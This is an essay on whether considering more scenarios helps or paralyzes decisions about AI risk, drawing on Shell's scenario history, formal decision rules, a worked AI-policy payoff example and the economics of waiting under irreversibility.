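# Does Considering More Scenarios Paralyze or Improve Decisions About AI Risk?

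## What a scenario set is, and what would count as paralysis or improvement

Scenario planning is a way of preparing for a future that nobody can forecast with confidence. Planners write several short accounts of how the world might go, then check their decisions against each one. Military planners took it up in the 1950s, oil companies followed around 1970, and people in government and at AI companies now use it to think about AI. Its users disagree about how many futures to consider. Some think a wide set protects an organization from bad surprises, while others think it makes the organization indecisive.

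### Scenarios, forecasts and options

A scenario describes one way the future could go, and planners use it to test decisions, whereas a forecast gives a best estimate of what will happen, sometimes with odds or a range. Forecasts work well when the causes have already happened. Pierre Wack, who ran scenario work at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, gives the example of heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, after which one can predict that the flood will reach Rishikesh within two days and Allahabad three or four days later. Forecasts do badly at turning points. Wack (1985) recalls in *Scenarios* that in the summer of 1981, the median prediction of five prominent forecasters was that the US economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

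An option is something the decision-maker can choose to do, while a scenario is outside their control. For a couple planning a June wedding in a garden, dry weather, steady rain and a gale are three scenarios, which together make up their scenario set. Their options are the garden, a rented marquee and the village hall. The hall is a robust option, meaning one that does acceptably well across most or all of the set. It wouldn't be their first choice in dry weather, but it would be acceptable in all three scenarios.

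People easily confuse scenarios with options, partly because "scenario" means different things in different fields. In film, it is a detailed plan for a production, but in strategic planning it is "the opposite of a plan", as J.P. Leemhuis of Shell Netherlands put it in 1983, in a line that opens *The Essence of the Shell Art*. The same event can also be an option for one party and a scenario for another. If a government is considering a ban on training very large AI models, the ban is an option for the government and a scenario for a company that trains them.

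The couple can look up how often it rains in June, but people deciding under deep uncertainty have no reliable figure like that. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which experts or stakeholders don't know, or can't agree on, how the system works, what the probabilities are, or how to value the outcomes.

Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes economies and societies on the scale of the industrial revolution, fits every part of that definition. Experts disagree about when it will arrive, about what would drive the change and about which results would be good. Several AI companies have responded with frontier safety frameworks, published rules that link what a company's models can do to the safeguards it must have in place. A typical rule runs like this: if tests show that a model could seriously help someone build a biological weapon,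 the company holds it back until stronger protections are ready. Every such rule has a scenario behind it, so a framework contains a scenario set even if its writers never use the word. (The UK government has written AI scenarios under that name.)

### Where the method came from, and what it did for Shell

Corporate scenario planning grew out of American nuclear strategy. Herman Kahn, a defense analyst notorious for arguing that a country could survive a thermonuclear war, founded a think tank called the Hudson Institute. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) traces how the institute brought the technique to corporations that had lost faith in their forecasts. Shell was an early client. Wack, then at Shell's French company, met Kahn in 1965, according to *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’* (Turnbull, 2022).

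At that time, Shell planned with a system that looked six years ahead and assumed more of the same. In 1971 Wack's group showed top management four scenarios for the oil market: business as usual, a tripling of the tax that producing countries collected, slow growth, and a shift to coal and nuclear power. The scenarios covered a wide range and each was internally consistent, but no action followed. Wack attributed this to the scenarios rather than to the managers' nerves. The managers routinely bet $5 million or $50 million on whether a well would find oil, but for drilling they had geological theory, similar rock formations to compare and familiar ways of spreading the risk. The scenarios presented them with uncertainty but gave them no way to judge it.

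The planners tried again in September 1972 with six scenarios in two families. In the A family, a disruption to oil supply came around 1975. The B family showed what would have to go right for the oil to keep flowing. One B scenario, "three miracles", required huge finds in every oil province at once, producing countries happy to drain their reserves, and no war or accident that called for spare supply. The scenarios got the attention of top management, which adopted scenario planning for the central offices and the larger national companies and decided to warn the governments of the big oil-consuming countries. Within months, though, Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centers were really acting on the scenarios. In hindsight, he thought six scenarios were "far too many".

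For 1973 the planners dropped the B family and made the disruption their baseline. They kept two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late, to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too early. In October war broke out in the Middle East, an oil embargo followed, and prices quadrupled. The managers then acted. Wack credits the better scenario design, but also grants that the events of October convinced anyone who still doubted. Because the more pointed scenarios and the oil crisis came so close together, this one case can't show which of them led the managers to act.

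Shell's own anniversary book (2013) calls the episode a "scenario success". Some historians are more skeptical. Jenny Andersson, in *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), writes of the "mythologization" of scenarios that followed Wack's articles, and Fosbrook has questioned whether the scenarios affected Shell's operating strategy at all. Turnbull examined Wack's papers and British government files and concludes that the scenarios influenced both the company and the British government.

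Jefferson (2022), who joined Shell as chief economist in January 1974, reports in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* that the highest oil price in the January 1973 scenarios was $6.15 a barrel. He had earlier given Shell's chairman a guess of $10 to $12, which was in line with the actual rise. He also traces "the Rapids", Wack's famous name for the 1973 set, to a report of October 1974, a year after the embargo. Others saw trouble coming without Shell's method. Madureira credits the American James Akins with guessing it alongside Wack and his colleague Ted Newland, and Turnbull notes that other oil companies also warned governments.

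Angela Wilkinson and Roland Kupers argue in Harvard Business Review (2013) that Shell-style scenarios were never really about prediction, so a defender can fairly say that the price doesn't matter much. In that case, the test is what Shell did, and one of the clearest examples of a scenario influencing a decision is a bad investment. The 1971 scenarios made nuclear power look attractive, and in 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomics, a reactor business. Gulf bought Shell out in 1981, after Shell had concluded that nobody could build the reactor at a profit.

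There is decent evidence that scenarios changed what Shell's senior people discussed and influenced some of its spending. The evidence that scenarios are why Shell coped with the oil shock is thin, because we can't observe how it would have done without them.

### Four ways to widen a set

"Considering more scenarios" can mean several different things, and Shell did all of them.

The three-miracles story is an example of adding a scenario. A new scenario matters to a decision only if it changes how the options compare. Adding "cloudy but dry" to the couple's list doesn't change the comparison, but adding a gale they had never thought about rules out the marquee.

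Stretching the range of a scenario set can make its worst case worse without adding any scenarios. In January 1971, Shell's forecasters couldn't conceive of oil above $2.75 a barrel by 1975. Two years later, the top of the range was $6.15. Such a change matters a great deal to planners who choose by the worst case, and much less to those who weigh each case by its probability and think the extreme unlikely.

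Each two-answer question added to a scenario set doubles the number of scenarios. Wack's early French exercise had four scenarios, based on whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce and whether France would keep its restrictive oil regime or liberalize it. A third question would have made eight scenarios, and a fourth sixteen. Wack's team noticed that developing even four in full detail would almost quadruple its work, and that such a bottleneck can paralyze the process before managers see any of the scenarios. A political question can remove options as well as change their results. For example, a plan that relies on a regulator's approval is no longer available if a new government abolishes the regulator.

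Splitting a scenario into finer versions adds no new future to the set. Shell split its disruption scenario by who would deal with the disruption (private enterprise, governments or nobody), and later by whether it struck before, during or after a business downturn. Splitting helps when the versions call for different preparations, and Wack says the downturn exercise led Shell to prepare for a much deeper slump. It can also distort probabilities. Suppose a manager gives equal weight to two scenarios, disruption and no disruption. If the manager then splits disruption into three versions and weights all four scenarios equally, the probability of disruption rises from one half to three quarters without any new evidence.

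### The two positions

People who favor wide scenario sets argue that overconfident decision-makers plan around the future they expect, which leads to policies that RAND calls "brittle to surprise". Paul Schoemaker made the same argument about business in *Scenario Planning* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 1995), using the examples of General Motors, which underrated the oil producers' cartel OPEC, and IBM, which underrated the personal computer. On this view, the harm comes from the scenario that nobody wrote. Schoemaker and Phadnis point out in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* (2025) that even Shell, with two decades of practice, failed to anticipate the fall of the Berlin Wall.

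People who distrust wide scenario sets point to managers who, after the presentation, ask what they are supposed to do. Most companies that create scenarios find it hard to base decisions on them, according to strategy+business. Fosbrook describes a futures group at the Stanford Research Institute that worked for US education officials around 1970. The group reduced more than forty plausible futures to five main ones, and in 1972 the federal department stopped the funding because it found the analysis unusable.

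A wide set of scenarios can also become an excuse for doing nothing. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a study of climate scenarios in the public reports of 24 major Australian companies. Many treated the exercise as box-ticking. Loose standards left room to cherry-pick favorable futures, and only some companies could point to a concrete change in investment, business model or risk management.

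None of these cases isolates the effect of considering more scenarios. The Stanford group's funder also wanted work on nearer-term problems, and the Australian companies might have treated the exercise as a formality whether they used two scenarios or ten.

Wack took both worries seriously. *A perceptive and persistent pioneer* reports that he judged a scenario set by what it leaves out and whether it leads to action. A set can easily pass one test and fail the other, so the two camps often cite good evidence about different tests.

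### What studies measure

Researchers studying whether scenarios help have measured at least six things: whether people make a decision, how late they make it, which option they choose, how confident they are, how accurate their beliefs are, and how things turn out. A good result on one of these is weak evidence of a good result on the others.

Shell's 1972 scenarios aroused interest but did not change most of the organization's behavior. The nuclear purchase was a prompt decision with a poor result. In one exercise that Schoemaker and Phadnis describe, senior transportation experts had wanted to build large freight projects immediately, but after working through four scenarios they preferred to build some of them in stages. This shows that their choice changed, but not that staging was right.

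Confidence is slippery too. Adding scenarios should make people less sure of themselves, and Schoemaker found that it sometimes does the reverse: people who had to think up reasons for extreme outcomes could end up with narrower ranges, because they didn't believe their own reasons. Lower confidence is an improvement only for someone who had too much of it. (Experiments on executives and field experts mostly stop at beliefs and choices, long before any results come in.)

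Whether scenarios appear to have helped also depends on when the effect is measured. Chermack and colleagues recount how leaders at NASA's Johnson Space Center rejected a set of scenarios at a 2006 retreat because they thought commercial human spaceflight unrealistic. A study that ended that year would have recorded a failure, but over time the center took up one of the rejected ideas, a role linking NASA with commercial and international partners, and formed alliances around it.

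### Paralysis, justified waiting, and a plan that passed its test

From outside, all three can look the same: the organization considered many futures and carried on as before.

Paralysis means failing to decide when delay is worse by the decision-maker's own standards. The clearest demonstration is a psychology paper, Tversky and Shafir's *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* (1992), which describes people who would take an option whether or not an event happened, yet hold back until they know whether it happened. In one of its problems, people waiting for an exam result could buy a holiday or pay a fee to put off the choice until they knew the result. Many paid the fee, but most people who already knew the result, whether a pass or a fail, did not. Someone who would buy the holiday either way gains nothing by paying to wait.

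A 2021 replication by Ziano and colleagues found this paying-to-know effect again, somewhat stronger than in the original (0.30 against 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1), according to *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications. A companion result about gambles did not replicate. So this kind of paralysis is real, at least with two scenarios and a small decision.

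Waiting is justified when useful information will arrive in time to make delay worth more than acting now. The freight experts' staging is a plausible case, since the early stages keep the later ones available while demand becomes clearer, but whether it was justified depends on dates and costs. If the wedding couple will have a reliable forecast on Tuesday and the village hall will hold their booking until Wednesday, they lose nothing by waiting. If the hall needs an answer on Monday, waiting loses them the hall, and it counts as paralysis if they already thought the hall too good to lose.

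Testing a plan against scenarios can also affect an organization's decisions when it mostly keeps the plan. Around 2011 the chemical producer Alchemy ran its existing supply chain strategy for Asia and the Pacific through four scenarios and prioritized the initiatives that could succeed in several of them. Schoemaker and Phadnis report that by mid-2014 those initiatives had advanced smoothly and the company was suspending the ones that suited only one scenario.

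Many real cases are hard to classify as paralysis or improvement. At a city water utility in the US, planners wrote diverse scenarios of future supply and demand, and most operating managers had no idea what to do with them. When someone proposed a second round ten years later, few people were interested. The exercise clearly failed, but it would count as paralysis only if the utility had put off a decision and itself recognized that the delay did harm. Schoemaker and Phadnis mention no such decision.

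## How the decision rule turns extra scenarios into action or inaction

Two organizations can look at the same scenarios and options, and one will act while the other does nothing, often because they use different decision rules. A decision rule is a procedure for choosing an option based on its possible outcomes. Few organizations write theirs down, but a committee that refuses anything with a downside has one, and so does a manager who averages the rows of a spreadsheet. The committee and the manager can react very differently to an additional scenario.

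### Five rules

Suppose a decision-maker can put a number, called a payoff, on how well each option would turn out in each scenario. In the formulas below, u(a, s) is the payoff of option a in scenario s, n is the number of scenarios, m is a minimum the decision-maker has fixed, and q is the status quo, meaning whatever continues if nobody decides anything.

| Rule | What the decision-maker does | Formula |
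|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight expected value | Takes the option with the highest average payoff | Maximize (1/n) × the sum over s of u(a, s) |
| Maximin | Takes the option whose worst payoff is highest | Maximize the minimum over s of u(a, s) |
| Minimax regret | Measures how far each option falls short of the best one in each scenario, and takes the option whose largest shortfall is smallest | Minimize the maximum over s of [best payoff in s − u(a, s)] |
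| Satisficing | Takes the option that reaches the minimum in the most scenarios | Maximize the number of s with u(a, s) ≥ m |
| Unanimity | Leaves the status quo only for an option that is better in every scenario | Accept a only if u(a, s) > u(q, s) for every s |

Equal weighting goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who argued in the 1770s that if you have no reason to think one case likelier than another, you should treat them as equally likely. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed maximin in 1950 for problems where the probabilities don't exist or the experimenter doesn't know them. According to *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954), Wald never really argued for the rule and said only that it might appeal to some people. Savage came up with the regret version himself, but he disliked the word "regret" because he thought it too emotional and worried that readers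 would assume people always find out what the better choice would have been.

Satisficing, Herbert Simon's term from the 1950s, means settling on something good enough. The unanimity rule comes from the economist Truman Bewley's *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley, 2002), which circulated from 1986. "Knightian" refers to the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risks with known probabilities from uncertainties without them.

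### A worked example

A government deciding what to do about advanced AI can keep its present laws, pass a licensing law that requires companies to get a permit to train the most capable models, or pay for response capacity. Response capacity means emergency teams, backup systems and medical stockpiles that help whatever caused the emergency.

In the steady scenario, AI keeps improving at its recent pace. In the fast scenario it overtakes human experts in most fields within a few years, and in the slow scenario progress stalls. The last scenario combines fast progress with a political breakdown, in which a new government closes the agency that enforces the AI laws. The payoffs are illustrative and run from 0 to 100.

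| Option | Steady | Fast | Slow | Fast with breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 50 | 10 | 70 | 5 |
| Licensing law | 65 | 70 | 50 | 0 |
| Response capacity | 60 | 45 | 60 | 35 |

Licensing does very well if AI advances quickly and somebody enforces the law. If AI stalls, it is a burden with little benefit. In a breakdown, it does slightly worse than no law at all, assuming companies had built their precautions around a regulator that no longer exists.

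Here is what the government would choose under each rule as its scenario set grows. The score that decides the matter is in brackets.

| Rule | Steady and fast | Slow added | Breakdown added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Licensing (67.5) | Licensing (61.7) | Response capacity (50) |
| Maximin | Licensing (65) | Licensing (50) | Response capacity (35) |
| Minimax regret | Licensing (0) | Licensing (20) | Response capacity (25) |
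| Satisficing, minimum 30 | Tie between the two new measures (2 of 2) | Tie between the two new measures (3 of 3) | Response capacity (4 of 4) |
| Unanimity | Either new measure | Status quo | Status quo |

With only the steady and fast scenarios, both new measures beat the status quo everywhere, so unanimity allows either. (Licensing also beats response capacity in both scenarios. Bewley assumes that nobody takes an option when another is better on every count, so he would have the government choose licensing.)

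After the slow scenario is added, a government that goes by averages, worst cases or regret still passes the licensing law. A government that requires unanimity across scenarios adopts neither measure, because the status quo scores highest if AI stalls, at 70 against 50 for licensing and 60 for response capacity.

Adding the breakdown scenario makes a government that decides by averages, worst cases or regret switch to response capacity, because a licensing law is no use when nobody enforces it. A government that satisfices previously had no way to choose between the two measures, but it can now rule out licensing, which misses the minimum in a breakdown. Under unanimity nothing changes, because response capacity still loses to the status quo in the slow scenario, and under this rule its 30-point advantage in a breakdown can't make up for that loss.

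The scenario that stops the government is the mildest of the four. Nearly every precaution has a scenario like it, in which the danger never arrives and the money is wasted. Someone will always include such a scenario for AI, so a government that acts only when a precaution beats the status quo in every scenario will tend not to act.

### What another scenario can and can't do

Whatever the numbers are, adding a scenario can never raise an option's worst case. The worst case is the lowest number in the option's row, and a new scenario adds a number to the row without changing the others. In the example, the best worst case among the options falls from 65 to 50 to 35 as the set of scenarios grows. For the same reason, an option's largest regret can never shrink, as long as the list of options stays the same.

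Under a unanimity rule, an option replaces the status quo only if it is better in every scenario considered. Adding a scenario can rule out an option that had passed, but it can't make an option that had failed acceptable, so no extra scenario, however alarming, can turn inaction into action.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) gives the general version for people who hold a set of possible probabilities. One set contains another exactly when the first set yields no additional unanimous preferences, meaning preferences that hold under every probability in the set, and exactly when it gives no option a better worst case.

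A lower worst case doesn't prevent a choice, because some option still has the least bad worst case, and a grim scenario can push a cautious government to act. Under unanimity, the grim scenario only adds another condition that must be met before acting. Averages can move either way. The status quo's average rises from 30 to 43.3 when the slow scenario is added, then falls to 33.75 when the breakdown is added.

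### Three ways out of the freeze

More scenarios can't end the freeze, but a better option can. Suppose planners redesign the response capacity so that the emergency teams spend quiet years on ordinary cyberattacks and disease outbreaks. The payoffs are now 60, 45, 72 and 35. The redesigned measure beats the status quo in all four scenarios, and although its margin in the slow one is only two points, that is enough under unanimity. Planners can use the slow scenario to work out what the measure has to be good for when the danger doesn't come, though they may not find an option that passes.

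Maximin and regret rank the redesigned measure and the original equally, although the redesign is 12 points better in one scenario and no worse in the rest. Both versions have a worst case of 35 and a largest regret of 25. Satisficing also ties them, and only averaging ranks the redesign higher (53 against 50). Savage's remedy is a separate principle, admissibility, which first removes any option if another is at least as good in every scenario and better in at least one.

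Rough agreement about probabilities can also make action possible. Bewley's own rule is less strict than the one in the table. His decision-maker has a set of ways to assign probabilities to the scenarios, and leaves the status quo for an option with a higher expected payoff under every assignment in the set. The two rules are equivalent only if, for each scenario, the set includes an assignment that makes it nearly certain.

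In the example, response capacity beats the status quo by at least 10 points in every scenario except the slow one, where it loses by 10. So if everyone puts the chance of the slow scenario below 50%, response capacity has the higher expected payoff, whatever else they disagree about. For licensing to beat the status quo in expectation when the set contains the steady, fast and slow scenarios, everyone has to put the chance of the slow one below three in seven, or about 43%.

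This calculation also helps to separate inertia from paralysis. A government that really has no view about the chance of a stall can stay put without breaking its own standards, but one that thinks a stall unlikely breaks them if it still cites a stall as its reason for doing nothing.

The remaining way to avoid paralysis is to add a second rule for cases where the first gives no answer. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues distinguish choices that you could convince other people are right from choices that other people can't convince you are wrong. The unanimity rule identifies the first kind. When it doesn't settle a decision that has to be made, they show how a cautious person can then use the worst-case rule. With the slow scenario in the set, a government that follows this approach has no unanimous case for either measure, so it compares worst cases and passes the licensing law. Paralysis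 therefore requires both a demand for unanimity and a habit of treating the lack of a clear winner as a reason to change nothing.

### Splitting one scenario into five

The planners could instead leave out the breakdown and split the slow scenario into five versions, such as one where chips run short and another where investors lose patience. The options do about equally well in each version. The payoffs over the seven scenarios add up to 410 for the status quo, 405 for response capacity and 385 for licensing, so a government that weights scenarios equally now does nothing instead of passing the licensing law.

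With three versions of the slow scenario, licensing and response capacity tie at 285. With four, response capacity leads, and with five, the status quo leads. By then the weight on a stall has risen from one third to five sevenths without new evidence, as happened when the manager split the oil disruption into three.

Under maximin the split changes nothing, because repeating a number five times doesn't change the minimum. The largest regret also stays the same, because each copy has the same best option and the same shortfalls as the original. Unanimity is unaffected too, because one objection is already enough to block a measure. If the versions are only near-copies, worst cases and regrets can shift by the small differences between them. Licensing might score 48 in one version instead of 50, but it would still have the best worst case.

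Adding scenarios can also change the choice under satisficing, because the rule counts the scenarios in which each option reaches a minimum. If the minimum is 65 and there is one slow scenario, licensing reaches it twice and the status quo once, so the government chooses licensing. With five slow scenarios, the status quo reaches it five times, and the government keeps the status quo instead.

*Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty* (2016) gives a stronger result about regret in energy planning. When costs are convex (roughly, when each further step away from the ideal amount costs more than the last), two "extreme" scenarios essentially determine the result, and the rest don't matter unless one of them becomes more extreme. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the AI example, which has just three separate options, but the example shows the same pattern. A government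 could drop the steady and slow scenarios from the full set of four, and the largest regrets would still be 60, 35 and 25. Regret therefore changes little when planners add middling scenarios, but it is sensitive to the extreme ones.

Ideally, a decision rule would be immune to splitting and sensible in other ways. The mathematician John Milnor approached this kind of problem by listing conditions that a good rule should meet, first in a 1951 RAND memorandum, *Games Against Nature*. The 1954 version includes the condition that duplicating a scenario shouldn't change the choice. But Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, proves that no rule can meet this condition along with four other plausible ones.

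The proof compares option A, which has payoffs 2 and 1 in two scenarios, with option B, which has payoffs 1 and 2. They are mirror images, so without probabilities they are equally good. Splitting the second scenario in two makes A (2, 1, 1) and B (1, 2, 2). If splitting doesn't matter, they are still equally good. Option C, with payoffs (2, 2, 1), is a mirror image of B, so B and C are equally good, and therefore so are A and C. But C is as good as A in the first and third scenarios and better in the second, so C should rank above A.

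The assumptions are that splitting a scenario doesn't matter, that mirror-image options are equally good, that "equally good" carries over from one pair to the next, that an extra option doesn't change how two others compare, and that an option which is never worse and sometimes better is preferred. They cannot all hold together. Maximin breaks the last assumption, as it did with the redesigned response capacity, and regret breaks the last two.

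Gustafsson concludes that sensitivity to splitting can't be a special objection to equal weighting, because it is an objection to every plausible rival too. I don't think that helps much in practice, since a planner who splits a scenario can still tilt the average without meaning to. Setting the weights before splitting fixes this. If a stall gets a weight of one third, five versions of it get one fifteenth each, and the licensing law stays ahead.

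### The case for and against each rule

Averaging uses every number in the table, always yields a choice, and adapts easily when somebody has real evidence about probabilities. Without such evidence, equal weighting gives a breakdown a 25% chance only because the table has four columns. That is above the 16% at which the government should switch from licensing to response capacity, assuming the steady, fast and slow scenarios split the remaining probability equally.

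Maximin suits decisions where the worst outcome is ruinous and can't be undone, and it needs no probabilities. But a single scenario can determine the decision, however far-fetched it is. Savage's example is a person with a ladder that may be defective. A new ladder costs 1 unit. Using the old one gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 through injury if it isn't. Someone following maximin throws the old ladder away, however strong the test evidence is that it's sound. This is awkward for AI risk, where people keep running tests, and it leaves no room for the value of waiting for better information.

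TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) note that maximin also breaks the condition that a bonus every option receives in one scenario shouldn't change the choice. Suppose an ally promises help worth 50 points in a breakdown, whatever the government has done beforehand. The gaps between the options stay the same, but under maximin the government goes back to licensing because the breakdown is no longer its worst case. A cautious minister might reply that this is reasonable, since the aim is to plan for whatever would hurt most.

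A milder form of maximin answers some of the criticism. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) starts from a puzzle posed by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever color they are betting on, and no single probability for the second urn can explain that. In the paper's model, people consider a set of probabilities and judge each bet by its lowest expected payoff over the set. A far-fetched scenario has limited influence under this rule because it is still weighted by probability. In the AI example, a government that puts the chance of a breakdown between 0 and 10% would still choose licensing, while one whose range runs up to 25% would choose response capacity.

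Minimax regret has a practical appeal for anyone whom others will judge in hindsight. Savage argues that you can tell a critic exactly how much you could lose by your choice, and the critic often can't do the same for the alternative. He found the rule acceptable mainly when that largest loss is small. When it isn't, the rule can ignore things that everybody knows. He imagines an even-money bet that ordinary car engines will be obsolete by 1970. Under minimax regret, which in his version allows random choices, you would flip a coin to decide whether to take the bet, though nearly anyone would have bet the other way.

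An option's regret also depends on which other options are available. With the steady, fast and slow scenarios, the government chooses licensing. If it also considers a subsidy for AI companies that scores 90 if AI stalls and 0 otherwise, its choice changes. Nobody would choose the subsidy, but it raises the best score in the slow scenario. Licensing's largest regret becomes 40 and response capacity's becomes 30, so the government switches to response capacity. Savage compared this to a shopper who takes a duck instead of a chicken after seeing that the butcher has geese. He accepted the objection, but answered that nobody claims the rule finds the best option. He saw it as a rule of thumb for cases where "best" is too vague to use.

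Satisficing is easy to explain, and it fits decisions with a real threshold, such as keeping hospitals open. Robust decision making, a method for testing options against large numbers of simulated futures, often relies on it. But the choice of threshold strongly affects the result. Response capacity wins by four scenarios to three with a minimum of 30, while licensing wins by three to two with a minimum of 50. The count also treats a near miss and a disaster alike. With a minimum of 30, licensing's 0 in a breakdown counts the same as a 29 would.

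Unanimity produces choices that are easy to defend to people who disagree, and it keeps the decision-maker from trading in circles. Someone who picks haphazardly between options they can't rank might swap A for B, B for C and C for A, paying a little each time. Someone who switches only for a clear improvement can't end up back at A this way. Bewley thinks the rule may also explain some ordinary behavior. An investor who can't pin down the odds of a new venture has to find it worthwhile under every probability in a large set, and so usually stays out. On this view, entrepreneurs are partly people who consider a smaller set of probabilities.

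However, Bewley treats inertia as an extra assumption, consistent with rationality but not implied by it, and he gives a case where it goes wrong. Someone borrows against an uncertain income without considering that they might later be offered insurance. When the offer comes, they turn it down because it isn't worth the price under some of the probabilities they accept. Had they planned for the offer, they could have borrowed slightly more, bought the insurance, and done better under every probability in their set. Inertia is easier to defend when a new option is a surprise than when people could have foreseen it, and licensing laws for AI are foreseeable by now.

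### Bodies where every member has a veto

A body in which every member can block a decision works much like the unanimity rule, with people in place of scenarios. Suppose three governments are negotiating, and one is sure that AI progress will be steady, one that it will be fast and one that it will be slow. If each accepts only measures that beat the status quo in the future it expects, the government that expects slow progress blocks both measures. Hill (2018) notes that preferences with gaps arise naturally in groups, and that some models of such preferences include a tendency to stick to the status quo.

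Savage considered a related rule for groups such as juries, whose members share the same goals but disagree about the facts. The group picks the option whose largest loss, as judged by any member, is smallest. He called the rule "flagrantly undemocratic" because an opinion counts the same whether one member holds it or fifty do. This is the same immunity to duplicates, but it looks less attractive when the duplicates are opinions held by different people. He also pointed out that members might lie about their beliefs to sway the decision.

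Real negotiators can compensate one another, which the table doesn't capture. If the payoffs were money, the government that expects fast progress would gain 35 from response capacity, and the one that expects a stall would lose 10. A side payment of 15 from the first to the second would leave all three governments better off by their own estimates. Bewley's remarks on wage bargaining suggest why such deals can still be slow. When the facts are vague, even honest parties may disagree and no outsider can say who is right, which leaves room for posturing. He argues that bargaining costs rise with the vagueness. Taking more scenarios seriously could therefore delay a body whose members each hold a veto, even when a deal exists.

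The veto protects whatever continues without a vote, which need not be inaction. Suppose a body considers only the steady and fast scenarios and passes the licensing law. The planners then add the slow and breakdown scenarios. Response capacity now looks better under every other rule, but it scores 60 against licensing's 65 in the steady scenario, so one member blocks the change and the law stays. If the body had started with response capacity, it would have kept that instead. If the law expires unless everyone renews it, one member can end it by voting against renewal.

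All of this is inferred from the structure of the rules. Bewley wrote that one can't be sure inertia is a fact of life, and he proposed experiments to find out, though he admitted that some would be "fraught with ambiguities". Members of real decision-making bodies also care about reputation, allies and the next negotiation, any of which could lead them to drop an objection they should keep according to the table.

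## When waiting is the right response to a wider range

In the AI example above, the government chose once and lived with the result. In practice, a government can often wait to choose until it knows more, and since the 1970s economists have worked out how much waiting is worth. They found that a wider range of possible outcomes can make waiting more valuable, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. An organization that considers more scenarios and then waits may therefore be acting sensibly.

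### Forests, highways and cartels

The idea came from arguments about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered wilderness that people can develop now or later but never restore. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, sets out a simple two-period version, which is easy to follow with made-up numbers.

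Suppose developing the land is worth 3 more than preserving it in the first period. In the second, there is a 75% chance that development will be worth 10 more and a 25% chance that wilderness will be worth 20 more. A planner who looks only at averages builds at once, gaining 3 now and an average of 2.5 later, or 5.5. But if the land's value will be clear by the second period, the planner can give up the 3 and build later only if building turns out better, for an average gain of 7.5. Arrow and Fisher called the extra value of keeping the choice open "quasi-option value". In this model, developing immediately is better only if the first-period gain exceeds the chance of regret times the size of the regret. Here the gain of 3 is less than 25% of 20, or 5, so the planner should wait.

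In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) studied a similar problem, a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

Bernanke applied the idea to business in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980; journal version 1983). His rule is to commit only if the cost of delay exceeds the chance that new information will show the commitment to be a mistake, multiplied by the size of that mistake. In his example, which resembles the oil shock that Shell faced, an energy cartel forms and nobody knows whether it will last. Companies can build machines that use a lot of energy or ones that save it. Both kinds make money whether or not the cartel survives, and idle resources earn nothing, so building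 something seems better than building nothing.

Yet waiting can be the better choice. Suppose the cartel has an even chance of surviving each year and investors value next year's output at 90% of this year's. They build nothing if, while the cartel lasts, energy-hungry machines earn less than 82% of what energy-efficient ones earn and, without the cartel, energy-efficient machines earn less than 82% of what energy-hungry ones earn. Raising all the returns can even stop investment if the gaps between them grow enough. Investment resumes when the cartel collapses, or when it has lasted so long that investors assume it is permanent.

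Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck reviewed this early work in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. The argument requires that the company can't get its money back and that it can delay the decision. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* describes both conditions as features of most investment spending.

### A measure that can't be undone

Suppose a government is considering a separate computer network for hospitals and power companies, so that AI-driven attacks can't spread to them. The network costs 10, which the government can't recover. If AI progress is fast, the network prevents damage worth 30. If progress is slow, the network is worth nothing. The odds are equal, so building it now has an expected value of 15 minus 10, or 5.

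The government could instead wait a year, by which time it will know whether progress is fast. Let r be the share of the benefit that survives the delay. Half the time progress turns out slow, and the government spends nothing. The other half, it pays 10 and gets 30r. Waiting is therefore worth half of (30r − 10), which is more than 5 only if r is above two thirds.

Now the planners widen the range. In the fast scenario the network prevents damage worth 50, and in the slow one it does harm worth 20 because hospitals are stuck with outdated equipment. The average benefit is still 15, and acting now is still worth 5. But waiting is worth half of (50r − 10), which is more than 5 if r is above 0.4.

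| Benefit if fast, if slow | Acting now | Waiting wins if r is above |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 0 | 5 | 0.67 |
| 50, −20 (both ends stretched) | 5 | 0.4 |
| 50, 0 (top stretched) | 15 | 0.8 |
| 30, −20 (bottom stretched) | −5 | Any r |

Stretching the bottom makes waiting more attractive because it makes a hasty commitment a bigger mistake. Stretching only the top favors acting, since a delay now loses a share of something larger. (In Bernanke's model the cost of delay is a fixed amount, so only the bad end of the range affects the decision.)

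A new scenario adds to the case for waiting only if the government would regret having acted in that scenario and could find out in time whether it is the real one.

### What reverses the argument

Waiting is worth little if the information comes too late. Bernanke notes that uncertainty that won't shrink soon has no effect on the investment decision, and Graham-Tomasi makes a similar point about people who can never find out that they chose wrongly. Suppose a year's delay leaves 80% of the network's benefit. Waiting is then worth 7 if the government is sure to learn the pace of progress by the end of the year, but only 2 if it learns nothing. So waiting beats acting now only if the information has a better than 60% chance of arriving on time. With the stretched range, a one-in-three chance is enough.

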